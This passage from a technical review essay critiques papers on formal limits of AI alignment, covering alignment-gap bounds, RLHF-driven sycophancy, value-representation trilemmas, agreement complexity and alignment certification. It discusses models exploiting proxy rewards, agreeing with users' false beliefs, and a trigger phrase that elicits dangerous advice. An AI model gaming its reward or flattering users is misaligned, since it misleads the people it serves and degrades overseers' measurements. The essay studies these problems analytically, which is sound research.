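The September 4 version then states a "Strong Trilemma", under which no method can combine strong optimization, faithful value capture and robust generalization. It argues that if the proxy contains any error, the gap goes to infinity as $\beta$ does. The same version's abstract says the paper does not offer an impossibility theorem.

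The gap can't go to infinity, because both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. The proof mistakenly uses a bound that holds only for small $\beta$. Near $\beta=0$, the gap is roughly a straight line whose slope is the covariance under the starting policy, and a rising straight line grows without limit. But as the optimization pressure $\beta$ grows, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest proxy reward. Once all the responses it produces have the same proxy reward, the covariance is zero and the gap stops changing.

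Another theorem in that version assumes that the covariance stays positive. If it stayed above some fixed $c>0$, the gap would grow by at least $c\beta$, which is more than 2 once $\beta$ exceeds $2/c$. That is impossible for rewards between 0 and 1. If the covariance shrinks toward zero while staying positive, the gap can keep rising, but only toward a finite limit.

The direction the theorem gives is also wrong in some cases. Suppose every prompt has two possible responses, with true utilities 1 and 0. The proxy scores them 0.9 and 0.1, so both scores are wrong. The starting policy chooses each response half the time. At pressure $\beta$, the probability of the better response is $p=1/(1+e^{-0.8\beta})$. The average true utility is $p$, the average proxy reward is $0.1+0.8p$, and the gap (proxy minus true) is $0.1-0.2p$.

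| Pressure β | Average true utility | Average proxy reward | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.89 | −0.10 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

More pressure always raises true utility, and the gap never exceeds 0. Changing the mix of prompts makes no difference, because every prompt has the same two responses.

This proxy equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times the true utility, so it ranks every pair of policies correctly, but the counterexample also works with a proxy that ranks some pairs wrongly. Let three responses have utilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The second proxy ranks a policy that always gives the worst response above one that always gives the middle one, so the two rewards are hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense. Yet if the starting policy chooses each response a third of the time, pressure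 steadily raises true utility from 0.5 toward 1, and the gap never rises above −0.09.

Neither example is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the optimized policy to do worse than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves, under its assumptions, that policies that maximize its corrected proxies never do worse than the starting policy.

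Ulurmak and Kurban reduce Gaikwad's bound to a list of possible causes of a gap, such as optimization pressure, misspecification, noisy measurement and changed conditions. They don't say how the gap depends on these causes. They write that stronger optimization may amplify an error in the proxy, but "it can also improve the latent target".

### The missing premise

A premise about where the proxy's errors lie would repair the theorem. If the covariance between $\hat R-U$ and $\hat R$ is positive at every pressure in some range, then by the identity the gap grows throughout that range. Another version covers extreme pressure. Suppose a single response $y^*$ has the highest proxy score, and the proxy overrates it by $\delta=\hat R(y^*)-U(y^*)$. As $\beta$ grows, the gap approaches $\delta$, so it eventually exceeds any tolerance smaller than $\delta$. In the two-response example, $\delta$ is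 −0.1. Swapping the two utilities makes it 0.9, and the gap then rises from 0 toward 0.9.

The gap between proxy reward and true utility can grow without harming anyone. If two responses have utilities 0.6 and 0.4 and proxy rewards 1 and 0, optimization pressure widens the gap from 0 to 0.4 while raising true utility from 0.5 to 0.6. True utility falls only if the covariance between $U$ and $\hat R$ is negative.

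The premise also has to hold at the optimization pressure that training applies. Suppose the starting policy gives a good response with probability 0.4999, a poor one with probability 0.5, and an exploit (a worthless response that gets a high proxy reward) with probability 0.0001. Their utilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 0.8, 0.2 and 1.

| Pressure β | Average true utility | Alignment gap |
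|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

At moderate pressure the exploit is still too rare to matter, and training helps, but at $\beta=50$ the policy uses the exploit about 80% of the time. Someone who measured the covariance only under the starting policy would have predicted that pressure helps.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same model of training and stated the premise. They studied *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For any behavior $g$, such as agreeing, they prove that training changes its average by exactly

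$$\frac{1}{Z_\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\;e^{\beta \hat R}\big).$$

Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with high reward. Under weak optimization pressure, this depends only on whether agreeing responses have higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing responses with extremely high reward can make sycophancy rise even when correcting responses have the higher average, as the exploit does in the example.

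They then tested how often the condition holds. For each question with a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. To increase the pressure, they had a model write $N$ answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. A universal law about pressure can't explain this result, because the same training can make a model more truthful on some questions and less truthful on others.

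The premise also suggests a remedy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that keeps sycophancy from rising, which is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. If every agreeing response gets a reward of 0.9 and every correcting response gets 0.7, the penalty is 0.2 at any level of optimization pressure. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a reliable detector of agreement, and strong optimization may exploit the detector's mistakes too.

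Measuring the gap is a further problem. Raters who compare responses reveal only differences in reward, so, as Shapira and colleagues note, the comparisons determine a learned reward only up to a constant. In the two-response example, adding 0.1 to both proxy rewards raises the gap by 0.1 at every pressure without changing the policy. A threshold such as "the gap exceeds 0" therefore means little for a reward learned from comparisons unless someone fixes the zero point.

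If the rewards are unbounded, the gap can be too, but it is not necessarily harmful. Suppose that under the starting policy, the true utility and the proxy's error are independent and both standard normal. Training at pressure $\beta$ shifts the mean of each to $\beta$. The gap then equals $\beta$ and grows without limit, but so does the true utility. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for other distributions. Optimization stays useful if extreme values are more common in the true utility than in the error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, strong optimization first stops helping and then does harm.

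By September 15, Gaikwad had added the premise, and the third version states that the gap grows on an interval *if* the covariance is positive there. In that version, however, pressure changes which prompts appear, while the responses to each prompt stay fixed. In an appendix, Gaikwad tries to extend the identity to a changing policy by using a covariance across prompts. This doesn't work, because that covariance is zero if the proxy prefers the same response equally strongly on every prompt, even though more pressure still makes the policy choose that response more often. Gaikwad also describes a simulation that would plot the gap against the pressure, but the paper has placeholders instead of figures.

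### Two worlds and a loss that is too large

The second version drops the assumption of infinite optimization pressure and concerns how much a system can learn from limited feedback. It uses a *two-world argument*, a standard method for proving lower bounds in statistics.

Suppose a company trains a health assistant that can answer each question cautiously or directly. On most questions both replies are equally good. On the remaining share $\alpha$, the hard questions, one kind of reply is better, but the company doesn't know which. In one possible world it is the cautious reply, and in the other it is the direct one. The company asks raters for their preferences, then chooses a policy. If the raters' answers look the same in both worlds, the company must choose the same policy in both, and that policy is wrong in at least one. The CAP proof uses the same idea, but there the isolated node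 receives no information. Here the answers may differ slightly between the worlds, so the proof has to measure how much the company can learn from them.

In this version, a wrong reply to a hard question loses at most $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the scale of the rewards. Gaikwad claims that any learner with limited feedback loses at least $\gamma/5$ on average. But mistakes are possible only on hard questions, so if a fraction $\alpha$ of the questions are hard, even a learner that gets all of them wrong loses at most $2\alpha\gamma$ on average. This is less than $\gamma/5$ if $\alpha$ is below 0.1. With 5% hard questions, for example, the claimed minimum loss is $0.2\gamma$, but the largest possible loss is $0.1\gamma$.

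The claimed bound is also false for somewhat larger values of $\alpha$, because it doesn't account for how rare the hard questions are. A company that ignores the raters and chooses between the two policies by coin toss loses at most $\alpha\gamma$ on average in either world, which is less than $\gamma/5$ whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.2.

The trilemma in this version is between helpfulness, harmlessness and faithfulness, and Gaikwad says it is not a theorem. The two-world argument doesn't support the trilemma, since it concerns a single true reward that the learner doesn't know, not three conflicting goals.

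### How many questions the third version requires

The third version corrects the scale by redefining $\gamma$ as the average loss, over all questions, from using the policy that is best in the other world. If 5% of questions are hard and a wrong reply to one of them loses a full point, $\gamma$ is 0.05.

On hard questions, suppose raters prefer the cautious reply with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the first world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the second. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, these are 60% and 40%. On all other questions they are evenly split. The KL divergence between the two worlds, for one label on a hard question, is

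$$\kappa(\varepsilon)=2\varepsilon\,\ln\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

or 0.081 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Since only a share $\alpha$ of questions is hard, $n$ questions provide a total divergence of at most $n\alpha\kappa$. By a standard inequality, anyone who guesses the world from data with divergence $D$ has an error probability of at least $\tfrac14e^{-D}$, if both worlds are equally likely beforehand. An error costs $\gamma$, so

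$$\text{worst-case loss}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}.$$

This bound shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows, which is good news for the learner. To bring the loss down to a target $\eta$, the bound requires

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{4\eta}.$$

The number of questions thus grows only with the logarithm of the precision. For $\alpha=0.05$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $\eta=0.001$, it is $\ln(12.5)/0.00405$, or about 623. A target ten times smaller adds about 568 more. In the abstract, however, Gaikwad says that any algorithm needs "exponentially many samples exp(n\*alpha\*epsilon^2)". Here $n$ is already the number of samples, so the expression can't be used to work out how many samples to collect. Gaikwad seems to have confused a loss that falls exponentially with a number of samples that rises exponentially.

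According to the abstract, a learner can escape this exponential barrier with a *calibration oracle*, a tool that identifies the hard questions. The method waits for the oracle to flag a question, asks the raters about it, and goes with the majority. A majority of $T$ such labels is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$. To reach the target, it needs about 196 labels on hard questions, and to find that many it must go through

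$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{\gamma}{\eta}\approx 3{,}912$$

questions on average. So the method that supposedly beats the barrier uses about six times as many questions as the barrier requires.

These two numbers don't show any advantage for the oracle, because the lower bound already covers learners who know which questions are hard. The proof fixes two worlds with the same hard questions and considers every possible learner, including one with the list of hard questions built in. That learner sees each question before deciding whether to ask the raters about it, so it can use the oracle's method without the oracle. For small $\varepsilon$, $\kappa$ is close to $8\varepsilon^2$, and the two formulas depend on $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way.

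A theorem showing that the oracle helps would have to let the hard questions vary, so that no single learner could have the right list built in. The health assistant example gives a rough idea of how many labels the oracle might save. Because both kinds of reply are equally good on ordinary questions, a company that can't recognize the hard ones can pool the labels from all questions and always use the more popular kind. Including the ordinary questions then shrinks the raters' preference from 10 percentage points to half a point.

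| Method | Questions needed for a loss of at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| Any method, according to the lower bound | At least 623 |
| Perfect oracle | About 3,900 |
| Flags 80% of hard questions and 10% of the others | About 16,500 |
| No flagging, all labels counted together | About 78,000 |

The last three rows use the same inequality for majority votes, so they give numbers of questions that are sufficient but may not be necessary. The perfect oracle reduces the number by a factor of $1/\alpha$, here 20, compared with the crudest method, which is useful but not exponential. False alarms also matter to a designer, but Gaikwad's formula for an imperfect oracle accounts only for the hard questions the oracle misses. It gives a minimum of about 4,900 for the third row, where about 70% of the flagged questions are ordinary ones with 50/50 random labels that dilute the vote.

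### When more feedback cannot help

The definition in the third version implies that raters favor the same reply in both worlds, whereas the calculation assumed that they favor different ones. Under the definition, a label favors the *truly better* reply with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the first world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the second. In the first world, the cautious reply is better, and 60% of labels favor it. In the second, the direct reply is better, but only 40% of labels favor it, so the company sees the same 60% preference for the cautious reply as in the first.

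Under that definition, neither 623 questions nor a million would be enough. The oracle wouldn't help either, because it identifies the questions on which raters may mislead but not whether they do. The abstract compares biased feedback to a broken compass that points the wrong way in some regions. A traveler who knows only that the compass may be reversed in a region can't correct for it. The proof, however, assumes that the labels differ between the two worlds, so its bound applies to feedback that is weak but informative.

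If the company also knew that raters are right more often than wrong, it could conclude from the 60% majority that the cautious reply is better. It needs an assumption about the raters that it can't get from the labels.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves a lower bound by constructing two cases that have different better actions but identical feedback. A learner chooses between two actions in each of $K$ rounds, and a budget $\omega$ limits the total deviation of the label probabilities from the true preferences over all rounds. Suppose $K$ is 1,000 and $\omega$ is 100. The better action can then have a true advantage of 0.1 while every label is a fair coin toss. Whatever the learner does, it chooses the worse action 500 times on average over the two cases, for a total loss of about 50. Adding more raters doesn't help, since their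 labels are coin tosses too. Unlike Gaikwad's bound, this one doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, because the labels contain no information about which action is better.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related limit on inferring people's preferences from their behavior when their degree of rationality is unknown. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or dislike it and choose badly. Observing the person in more situations can't settle such questions, and preferring simple explanations isn't enough either. The learner also needs what the paper calls normative assumptions, which the learner can't deduce from observations alone. This limit on value capture doesn't depend on optimization pressure.

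### Three objectives with different best actions

The third version contains one correct result that resembles a trilemma. Take three objectives, and suppose that on a share $\alpha_S$ of prompts each has a different best action. Suppose also that on these prompts, the best action for each objective beats every other action by at least $m$ on that objective. Any single action is best for at most one objective, so it loses at least $m$ on each of the other two. Gaikwad concludes that the three losses, averaged over all prompts, add up to at least $\alpha_S m$. The argument supports a bound twice as large:

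$$\text{loss}_1+\text{loss}_2+\text{loss}_3\;\ge\;2\,\alpha_S\,m.$$

At least one objective therefore loses at least $\tfrac23\alpha_S m$. For example, suppose that on 2% of prompts the most helpful reply is a full answer, the most harmless is a refusal and the most faithful is a question about what the user meant, and that each beats the alternatives on its own objective by at least 0.3 points. The losses then add up to at least 0.012 points per prompt, so some objective loses at least 0.004. If all the margins are exactly 0.3, a policy that uses each kind of reply on a third of these prompts makes every objective lose exactly 0.004. An appendix generalizes the result to any number of objectives but overstates it. For three objectives it gives $3\alpha_S m$, which is too large because each objective's best action causes no loss on that objective.

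The result holds even for a designer who knows all three objectives exactly, so it doesn't depend on biased feedback, optimization pressure or generalization. On the prompts in question, any two of the objectives conflict, so a policy can fully satisfy only one of the three, not two. The theorem assumes this conflict and doesn't prove that it occurs. To apply the bound to a real assistant, a developer would have to measure how often the best replies under each objective differ and by how much.

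## Representing many people's values with limited data and computation

People disagree about what a good reply is, which is a problem for a company whose assistant is used worldwide. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) imagine, in *Position*, a direct, assertive reply that raters in San Francisco call helpful and raters in Tokyo call harmful because it is impolite. If the company collects labels from both cities, the labels conflict more often and the learned reward becomes noisier. If it then keeps the model closer to its starting point to limit the effect of the noise, the model favors the majority's preferences. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that no system trained with RLHF can represent diverse values, be robust and be trained with a practical amount of data and computation all at once, a limit they call the Alignment Trilemma.

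Let $V_h(\pi)$ be the value that person $h$ assigns to policy $\pi$. The paper defines the three properties as follows:

- A policy is *ε-representative* if the company's estimate of its average value, $\hat V(\pi)$, which comes from the learned reward, is within $\varepsilon$ of the population's true average: $\big|\mathbb E_h[V_h(\pi)]-\hat V(\pi)\big|\le\varepsilon$.
- A training procedure is *polynomially tractable* if the number of labels is polynomial in the dimension of the problem, $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$, and the amount of computation is polynomial in the number of labels and the dimension.
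- A policy is *δ-robust* if, when someone draws a perturbation such as a hostile prompt or a change of conditions, the population's average value stays above a minimum $V_{\min}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

### An exponential bound without a proof

In the abstract, Sahoo and colleagues say they prove that a global population requires at least on the order of $2^{d_{\text{context}}}$ operations if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01 and $\delta$ below 0.001. The introduction gives a more detailed bound,

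$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\kappa\,2^{d_{\text{context}}}}{\varepsilon^2\,n\,\delta}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least some constant multiple of". The paper contains no proof of either. It states the trilemma informally, and the section on limitations refers to "our complexity sketches". On the conference's checklist, Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless answered yes when asked whether every theoretical result has a complete and correct proof.

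The formula is also hard to interpret. The paper doesn't define $\kappa$ or explain how to count $d_{\text{context}}$, the number of dimensions of the context. Elsewhere $n$ is the size of the population, but here it is in the denominator, so the bound falls as the population grows. With $\kappa=1$, 50 dimensions, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is about $10^{16}$ operations for a million people and $1.4\times10^{12}$ for eight billion, so serving the whole world would have a lower minimum than serving one city. Both numbers are far below the more than $10^{25}$ operations that companies now use to train a large language model. With 100 dimensions, the bound for eight billion people is $1.6\times10^{27}$, so whether it exceeds current training runs depends on how the dimensions are counted.

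A second estimate in the paper does grow with the population, requiring at least as many samples as the number of people times the number of perturbations, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. This can't be right for a single policy under a single perturbation, because asking everyone once gives the exact average, while the formula with $\varepsilon=0.01$ requires 10,000 times as many answers. Sahoo and colleagues add that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, but NP-hardness alone doesn't imply that it takes exponential time.

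### How many people a company has to ask

The definition of representativeness requires the company to estimate a policy's average value to the population accurately, but it does not require the policy to serve anyone well. If half the population values a policy at 1 and the other half values it at 0, the policy is perfectly representative as long as the company estimates the average as 0.5. A policy that everyone hates is also perfectly representative if the company estimates its average value as 0.

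Measuring an average is also cheap. If $m$ people are chosen at random and their values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(\text{error}>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with a failure probability of 0.001, the company needs $\ln(2000)/(2\times0.01^2)$, or about 38,000 people. The formula doesn't depend on population size, so the same number is enough for a country or the world. Sahoo and colleagues say global representation requires 10 to 100 million samples.

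The difficult part is choosing people at random. According to Sahoo and colleagues, current systems rely on roughly 1,000 raters, mostly from rich Western countries, and have an error of about 0.3. With 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole population, the error would almost certainly be below 0.062. If the estimate of 0.3 is right, most of the error comes from who the raters are, and hiring a million more from the same countries wouldn't remove it.

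Training adds a complication because it chooses among many policies. The policy that looks best may be one whose estimate happens to be too high, so all the estimates have to be accurate at once. With $K$ policies, the chance that at least one estimate is off is at most $K$ times as large, and the required number becomes

$$m=\frac{\ln(2K/0.001)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose 50 yes-or-no features describe the user and the request, which makes $2^{50}$ possible contexts. Each rater sees one randomly chosen request and scores both possible replies, so a single set of ratings can evaluate every policy.

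| Policies to choose from | Ratings that are enough for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 |
| 1 million | 107,000 |
| $2^{50}$, about a million billion | 211,000 |
| Every rule that assigns a reply to each context | $4\times10^{18}$ |

In the last row, the number of ratings does have to be exponential in the number of features, because a policy that can treat every context separately may be right in all the contexts that people rated and wrong in all the others. This exponential bound comes from the number of unrelated contexts and has little to do with the number of people.

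### Robust on average, robust against an attacker

Sahoo and colleagues describe robustness as acceptable performance "across worst-case perturbations", but they define it using a randomly drawn perturbation, so a system can meet the definition and still fail in the worst case. Suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that makes an assistant give dangerous advice. With random prompts, the assistant fails once in a million times, which easily satisfies $\delta=0.001$, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make it fail every time.

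A tester can check the random version without searching for attacks. If the policy does acceptably in about 6,900 randomly drawn situations, the tester can be 99.9% confident that it fails in less than 0.1% of them. It makes no difference how many situations are possible. (Finding out what the population thinks in each one takes ratings too, but their number doesn't explode either.)

Under these definitions, a degenerate system can have all three properties, so the trilemma as stated is false. Suppose a refusal is worth 0.3 to everyone in every situation and $V_{\min}$ is 0.3. An assistant that refuses everything never falls below the minimum, takes almost no computation to train, and has an average value that is easy to estimate. Raising $V_{\min}$ beyond what any policy can achieve doesn't fix the trilemma, because robustness would then be impossible even without the other two properties.

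Some of the paper's advice is sensible even without a theorem. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that developers focus on a core set of values, such as about 30 human rights, or test against 100 realistic scenarios instead of $2^{100}$ contexts, and state which choices they made. They also want companies to disclose how accurately a system represents each demographic group. This would reveal dissatisfaction among minorities that the average in their definition hides.

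### Agreement as a communication problem

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) also argues that representing all human values takes too many resources, but it states theorems about an explicit model. It builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 result on when rational people can disagree and Scott Aaronson's 2005 study of how many messages they need to nearly agree.

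The setting has $N$ agents, some human and some AI, and $M$ objectives, such as helpfulness or privacy. Each objective assigns a score from 0 to 1 to each of the $D$ possible states of the world. Every agent starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each state, and private information that rules out some states. The agents announce the scores they expect and revise their expectations after each announcement. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected scores differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability above $1-\delta$.

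The agents only have to agree on a forecast, which may be poor. Suppose a medical reply is safe if the dose it recommends matches the patient's age group. One reviewer knows whether the patient is an adult or a child, the other knows whether the dose is high or low, and each considers the two possibilities for the unknown fact equally likely. Both always expect a safety score of 0.5, so they agree before communicating, even though their combined information would show whether the reply is safe.

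### How the cost grows with objectives and agents

Nayebi's general lower bound says that for some objectives, states and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M\,N^2\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits. It applies even to agents with unlimited computing power. Taking the hidden constant as 1, five objectives, ten agents and $\varepsilon=0.01$ require about 3,300 bits, less than half a kilobyte. A thousand objectives and a thousand agents require less than a gigabyte.

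Requirements like these become unmanageable only if $M$ or $N$ is enormous, for instance if there is a separate objective for each of exponentially many states. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". The theorem supports that conclusion only if human values consist of that many unrelated objectives, which is a claim about people that the theorem doesn't prove.

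The factor $N^2$ is also doubtful. The proof in the extended version, Nayebi (2025), uses an example in which each agent knows one random number and the objective is the sum of all the numbers. The proof adds up the communication required for every pair of agents, as if a message could inform only one pair. But the agents can all send their numbers to one agent, who calculates the total and reports it to the rest.

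The scores also have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which turns the sum into an average. Before any message, two agents' estimates of the average of $N$ numbers between 0 and 1 differ by less than $1/N$, because each agent knows only one of the numbers. With 100 agents and $\varepsilon=0.01$, they agree to within $\varepsilon$ from the start. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, collecting the numbers centrally takes about 2,000 bits, while $N^2\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 100,000. This example therefore doesn't need communication that grows as $N^2$, though some other example may. The linear growth with $M$ is better supported, since messages about one objective don't help with an unrelated one.

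### The number of states and the matching algorithm

The number of states enters through a stronger bound for a narrower class of methods:

$$M\,N^2\,\big(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $\nu$ measures how far apart the agents' priors are. If one person assigns two states probabilities of 70% and 30% and another assigns 50% to each, the distance is 0.4. The bound covers methods in which one bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by no more than a fixed factor, and in which agents first work out a common prior using a particular set of equations. In a June 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, Nayebi called this "well-behaved" communication. Whether a method outside this class can avoid the factor $D$ remains open.

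Nayebi also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, in at most about

$$M N^2 D+\frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. The agents pass their expectations around a network, and as long as they disagree, some agent gets a surprising message within about $N$ messages and rules out a state or more. Each of the $N$ agents can do this fewer than $D$ times, so after about $N^2D$ messages per objective their beliefs are compatible with a common prior. They adopt that prior and continue until their expectations are close enough, which accounts for the second term. The result still holds if agents announce only "high", "medium" or "low".

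For the restricted class, the upper and lower bounds grow with $D$ in the same way. Nayebi calls them tight up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be huge. For five objectives, ten agents and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the second term is about 12 trillion messages, compared with about 1,700 bits for the general lower bound.

In Nayebi's algorithm for agents with limited computing power, the agents estimate one another's beliefs by drawing samples. Even with two agents, one objective, a common prior and very loose tolerances, the algorithm is only guaranteed to finish within 10 to the power of about 19 trillion steps. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that the task is hard.

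There is a lower bound for sampling methods, but it has a different weakness. Suppose one reviewer thinks one request in a million is an attack and another thinks none are. Finding this difference by sampling takes about a million draws, and if the probability of an attack shrinks exponentially with $D$, the number of draws grows exponentially. But a disagreement about one request in a million changes the expected score by at most one millionth, so reviewers with no private information already agree to within any ordinary $\varepsilon$. The example matters in practice when the rare event is a catastrophe, whose harm a scale from 0 to 1 may not capture.

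These bounds suggest that a limited number of samples will miss rare, dangerous states. Nayebi infers from them that reward hacking is "globally inevitable", but the model contains no policy trained toward a high proxy reward, so the bounds don't establish that training would exploit those states. Inevitability under the definitions of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues or Laidlaw and colleagues would need a separate proof.

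### What Nayebi's model assumes about people

Nayebi's agents are honest, update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and know what kinds of information the others have. In the version with limited computing power, each agent must still be able to sample from the others' beliefs. Nayebi defends these assumptions as a best case, arguing in a talk that designers should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient for ideal, cooperative agents.

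That principle holds only if people have to accomplish the same task as the ideal agents, and often they don't. For example, a committee of 1,000 members can settle 1,000 questions by voting, which takes a million ballots but doesn't require the members to end up with the same expectations. Designers got around some impossibility theorems about networks in a similar way, by weakening their requirements.

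A more serious limitation is that all agents use the same scoring function for each objective and disagree only about which state the world is in. The raters in San Francisco and Tokyo may know the same facts about a reply and still score it differently. One could fit this into the model by making "directness is good" part of the state, but the algorithm then has both groups adopt a common prior about whether it is. Real people may have no reason to adopt one, and a company that adopted one for them would erase the diversity it set out to represent.

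Nayebi's work gives designers reason to keep the list of independent objectives short and to concentrate testing on the states where mistakes do the most harm. Nayebi has proposed one such short list for AI systems that let people correct them. The model does not cover how to decide whose values belong on a list when people want different things. Sahoo and colleagues raise that question but do not give a definition that would make it possible to answer.

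### A definition that would make the trilemma provable

For a provable version of the RLHF trilemma, representativeness has to measure how well a policy serves people compared with the best reply available to them. Suppose $d$ yes-or-no features describe the user and the request. In each of the $2^d$ contexts there are two specific replies, and the people concerned value one at 1 and the other at 0. Their preference in one context reveals nothing about preferences in any other. A vague reply is worth 0.5 everywhere. Almost all everyday requests fall into a small number of common contexts, say $d^2$ of them. The three properties could then be:

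- Representative: in everyday use, replies fall short of the best available value by at most $\varepsilon$ on average.
- Robust: no change in the mix of contexts raises the average shortfall by more than $\delta$.
- Tractable: the company asks people a number of questions that is polynomial in $d$.

Any two of the three properties can be achieved together. A company can ask about the common contexts and guess in the rest, which gives up robustness. It can always give the vague reply, which gives up representativeness. It can also ask about every context, which gives up tractability.

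If $\varepsilon+\delta$ is below one half, no company can guarantee all three. A representative and robust policy has a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon+\delta$ in every context, because the mix could change to consist of that context alone. If the company never asked about a context, its policy there is the same whichever reply people prefer, so the shortfall is at least one half in one of the two cases. The company therefore has to ask about all $2^d$ contexts, which means about $10^{15}$ questions for 50 features. The proof of CAP uses the same argument, with a lost message in place of the unasked question.

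The proof depends on the premise that contexts are unrelated, but real preferences surely have some structure. If each feature added a fixed amount to the value of a reply, and people could report values exactly, 51 questions per reply would be enough for 50 features. Sahoo and colleagues recommend research on structured models of values for this reason. Before accepting that representing many people's values takes too much data and computation, a company could test how well preferences in some contexts predict preferences in others.

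## Certifying that a system is aligned

Even a company that knew exactly what people want would still have to confirm that its system provides it. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether any procedure could do this with the force of a mathematical proof, and concludes that none can. In Agarwal's framework, a checker receives a system and answers "aligned" or "unaligned". The trilemma is that no checker can have all three of these properties:

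- Soundness: it never passes a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time is polynomial in the size of the system.

A system is a function $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. An alignment score $A^*(\theta)$ between 0 and 1 rates its behavior over all possible inputs, and the system is aligned if the score is at least $1-\delta$.

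Agarwal supports the trilemma with two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete checker can't be fast, and the second is that a sound and fast checker can't be complete. Both mean that no checker is sound, complete and fast. The theorems differ only in their premises, so either would establish the trilemma if its premises held.

### Hard problems and Rice's theorem

The theorem about speed has one part for simple networks and another for systems that can run any program. In a *ReLU network*, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that finding an input on which such a network violates a given linear condition is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check). Units that switch on and off can imitate the parts of a logical formula, so one can build a network that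 has a bad input exactly when a given formula can be true. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time checker is right about every network.

For systems that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem. The proof starts by supposing that a checker could always tell whether a program ever does something harmful. Given any harmless program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that runs $P$ and then, if $P$ ever stops, does something harmful. $Q$ is harmful if and only if $P$ stops, so the checker could tell whether $P$ stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

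Agarwal acknowledges that this part doesn't cover deployed language models, which read a limited amount of text and calculate with limited precision. In principle, one can check such a model by trying every input, but a model that reads up to 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, too many to try. Only the NP-hardness result applies to these models, and it concerns particular conditions on networks. Agarwal extends it to "any non-trivial alignment property", but the paper's own example shows that this is too broad.

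### A checker that can read the parameter

In the theorem about completeness, a fast checker can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for every finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them. The checker must then give both systems the same verdict, so it either passes the misaligned one, which makes it unsound, or rejects the aligned one, which makes it incomplete. This is an indistinguishability argument, like the proof of CAP.

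Agarwal gives an example using classifiers with a single parameter. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and $f_\theta(x)$ is 1 if $x>\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The alignment score is the share of inputs that get a 1, so $A^*(\theta)=1-\theta$. With a tolerance of 0.05, a classifier is aligned if $\theta\le 0.05$. The classifier with $\theta=0.04$ is therefore aligned and the one with $\theta=0.06$ is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a checker that tests no input there can't distinguish them.

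But Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, and even limits its running time by the size of $\theta$. Such a checker can compare $\theta$ with 0.05 in one step and is never wrong, so it is sound, complete and fast. The proof fails at the step from equal outputs to equal verdicts, because two classifiers that agree on every tested input still have different parameters.

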